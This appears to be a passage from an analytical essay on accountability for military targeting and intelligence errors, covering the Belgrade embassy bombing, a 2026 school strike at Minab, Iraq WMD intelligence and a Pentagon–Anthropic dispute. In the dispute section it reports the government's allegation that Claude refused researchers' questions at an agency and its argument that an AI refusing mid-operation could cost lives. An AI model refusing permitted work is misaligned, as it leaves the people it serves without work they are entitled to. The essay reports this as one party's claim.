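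George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress that July. An officer had the intended target's street address and estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, using a method meant for land navigation. Other staff should have noticed that the coordinates belonged to an embassy, but the military and intelligence databases still listed the address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the target was in the right place, but the strike went ahead.

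China rejected the US explanation that the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was a mistake. American weapons' reputation for accuracy probably made the explanation harder to believe. Crowds stoned the US embassy in Beijing for days with the ambassador inside, and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. President Clinton apologised publicly within days, and by the end of 1999 the US had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy building. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

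The Minab strike killed about fifty times as many people as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US hasn't accepted responsibility for it, so the number of deaths can't explain how the victims' governments reacted. In 1999 the US wanted China's cooperation at the UN and was negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization. Iran was already at war with the US and had little cooperation left to suspend. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a strike error has the greatest diplomatic consequences when the victims' government can withhold something the attacking country wants.

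### The aftermath of Minab

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the school strike, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump gave two different defences in public. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). On 24 June he also said "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Yet Admiral Cooper had already conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

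Denial was difficult because so much of the evidence was public. The UN's human rights chief spoke of "bombed-out classrooms and grieving parents" in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*. DeCamp gives the Minab prosecutor's count of the dead pupils as 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

In March, the UN human rights office said that the forces behind the strike on an Iranian girls' school had to investigate it, publish their findings and ensure redress, according to JURIST's *UN demands investigation into US-Israeli strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US had aimed at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly.

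Whether the strike was a war crime depends mainly on whether anyone was aware that the target might be a school, because a commander who honestly and reasonably mistakes a school for a barracks doesn't normally commit one. Even if senior commanders overrode warnings about outdated records, as CNN's sources said, that doesn't show that any of them suspected a problem with this target.

The emphasis on awareness also puts a commander who ignores a warning in more legal danger than one who never saw it, so a nervous staff might prefer software that gives fewer warnings. The duty to verify partly counteracts this incentive, because failing to check can also be a breach.

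The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the finding isn't legally binding and that the White House and State Department rejected it. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it probably had little access to American records. According to Reuters, the mission said that the US relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, which is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account that the building was on the list because of an old label.

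In the same report, the mission also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it would be hard to dismiss the mission as biased towards Iran.

At home, the pressure has come mainly from Congress. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat. They noted that if Iranian officials' count of more than 175 dead is correct, the strike would be the American military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth. One of its articles links the strike to Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection.

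The House's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon hand over the investigation's final report within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon could delay the handover by keeping the investigation open, which would be harder if the bill set a fixed date. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still described it as ongoing in October.

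### A wrong assessment and a war

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The US and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

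The assessment itself harmed nobody, but the war that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and, according to the monitoring group Iraq Body Count, more than 100,000 civilians by the end of 2011.

People dispute how much of this to attribute to the intelligence error, because political leaders chose the war and may have wanted it anyway. President Bush said in 2005 that he would still have invaded had he known what he knew by then. But even if the assessment made the war only 10 percentage points more likely, it would account for at least 10,000 expected civilian deaths, more than 60 times the toll at Minab. An intelligence error can therefore do far more harm than a strike error, even if it is only a small part of the reason for a war.

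Yet individuals faced lighter consequences for the Iraq failure. Tenet, who ran the CIA during both failures, dismissed an officer over the embassy bombing. After Iraq, he resigned for what he called personal reasons, and Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. American voters re-elected Bush in 2004.

The wrong approval of 2002 led to distrust years later. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria over a chemical attack near Damascus, and Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272. Prime Minister David Cameron said during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Members had other reasons to vote no, but the earlier error made it harder to persuade people with much better founded intelligence.

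### How a wrong record becomes a wrong strike

Many of the American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence passed his claims to the Americans, who turned them into about a hundred reports. An analyst who read about the laboratories in several reports could easily have mistaken the repetition for confirmation.

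The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that another source on the laboratories was a fabricator. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, however, the agency didn't withdraw his earlier report, which was then used in the October assessment and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN.

A strike error can develop in the same way. An analyst records a finding about a building for one purpose, such as estimating the size of an enemy's navy, where it matters little whether that one building has closed. Others copy the record, perhaps without the date or the analyst's doubts. Years later, a planner looking for targets selects the building from the database, and reviewers who consult the same database agree with the choice.

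Suppose a database describes 10,000 sites and 100 of the descriptions are wrong. In peacetime the errors cause little harm. If a war begins and the army attacks 1,000 of the sites without checking them again, it will make about 10 wrong strikes, although the database is no worse than it was the day before. (These numbers are invented.)

Planners and commanders have the legal duty to verify targets, but they may be the people furthest from the original evidence. They can fulfil this duty only if someone checks that the record is reliable enough for its new use. In Belgrade, the reviewers would have had to ask whether the officer's method for locating the arms agency was precise enough for an airstrike, since it might have been adequate only for directing a visitor to the right neighbourhood.

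### A drone with nobody aboard

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The US said the drone was over international waters, Iran said it was in Iranian airspace, and each government published coordinates to support its claim. If Iran was right, this was an unusual surveillance error, because the mistake was in navigating the drone rather than in interpreting the data it collected.

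The drone cost more than $100 million, but nobody died when it was lost. Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then called them off. He said he had been told the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He added that a crew aboard "would have made a big difference". An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American plane nearby.

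In 2001, an American surveillance plane with 24 people aboard collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. Because the Chinese pilot died and China detained the American crew, neither government could treat the incident as only a loss of equipment. China released the crew after 11 days, once the US had said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

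These are only two incidents, and the death of the Chinese pilot would have mattered even if the American plane had been a drone. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) is better evidence because it varied the type of aircraft. Groups of national security professionals retaliated less forcefully for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, but they were more willing to send a drone. Drones could therefore make losses more common, though each would be less dangerous. Still, in 2019 the US came within minutes, by Trump's account, of answering the loss of a drone with strikes that might have killed about as many people as died at Minab.

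### Surveillance that makes no mistake

Surveillance can also lose legitimacy without any error. A system that correctly recorded where every citizen went would violate people's privacy, and its accuracy would make the violation worse.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, involved objections about both reliability and rights. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It said that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans "constitutes a violation of fundamental rights", as quoted in Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

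Sufficiently reliable models would remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but not its objection to surveillance, since better models could be used to watch more people more closely.

The Pentagon argued that people could die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, the government said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

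Both sides have a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves those limits to Congress and the courts, which have more democratic authority than a supplier does. But people rarely learn that a government is watching them, so they have trouble challenging the surveillance. The relatives of people killed by a missile know what happened to them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists suing couldn't show that the government was intercepting their calls or certainly would.

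On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

In August a California judge called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The court held that this law, unlike the first, doesn't require a bad motive. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith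 Freehills Kramer, 2026). The law firm reported in mid-November that Anthropic was still challenging the decision.

Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic's challenge. They argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before the formal determination and found the reasons afterwards, and that punishing a company for its safeguards will discourage other companies from having them. The rulings concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so they don't settle whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be legitimate.

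### Who answers when many people approve

Involving more approvers can make a decision more legitimate, as it did before the Iraq war, at least within the United States. Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. When the expected weapons were not found, the same votes helped to spread the responsibility. Members could say that the agencies had misled them, and the White House could say that Congress had seen the same intelligence. According to the Washington Post, no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the classified assessment, whose full text described the doubts of dissenting agencies in more detail.

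The UN Security Council had reports from its own weapons inspectors in Iraq, and most of its members wanted the inspections to continue. Its refusal to authorise the 2003 Iraq war did a lot to damage the war's legitimacy abroad. Approval seems to be worth more when the approver has its own sources of information and might refuse.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of *many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish someone who had little influence on the outcome, and blaming everyone, which makes it hard to distinguish those who caused the harm from those who tried to prevent it. He preferred to ask what each person did or failed to do, what they knew, and whether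 they had a choice.

The Minab investigation is a clear case of many hands. Officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. By Thompson's test, the analyst who recorded the change in 2019 bears little blame, and any commanders who knowingly bypassed warnings would bear much more. Not knowing about the school is a weaker excuse for a reviewer whose job was to find out. Hegseth is responsible for cutting the staff who might have looked at the school, even if he didn't know about it, but Massie's resolution would still need evidence that the cuts contributed to the strike.

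The wrong person may also be held responsible for an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. When a partly automated system fails, the nearest person may be blamed despite having had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the reactor, although its instruments had misled them.

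An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target from a machine's list is in a similar position. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. If the witnesses are right, adding an approver may give the public someone to blame without improving the army's checks.

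The CIA officer dismissed over the Belgrade embassy bombing is a less certain example. The officer had real control over the method used to locate the building, but other people had left the embassy's new address out of the databases. At Minab, blame could also shift from people to Maven. No court can punish a program, so blaming it protects everyone involved unless investigators also ask who bought it, tested it and told the staff what it could do. In the Modern War Institute essay, Michael Santoro proposes extending responsibility beyond the operators, which would cover these people.

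An army could reduce both problems by making each approver responsible for a particular fact. One named officer would certify that somebody had looked at a recent picture of the site, and another that no public map showed a school there. The commander would certify that any remaining doubts were acceptable. Investigators could then tell whose check had failed, and junior officers would answer only for what they had the time and means to find out. But officers who must sign for a fact might refuse to approve valid targets to protect themselves, which would matter more with the truck than with the compound.
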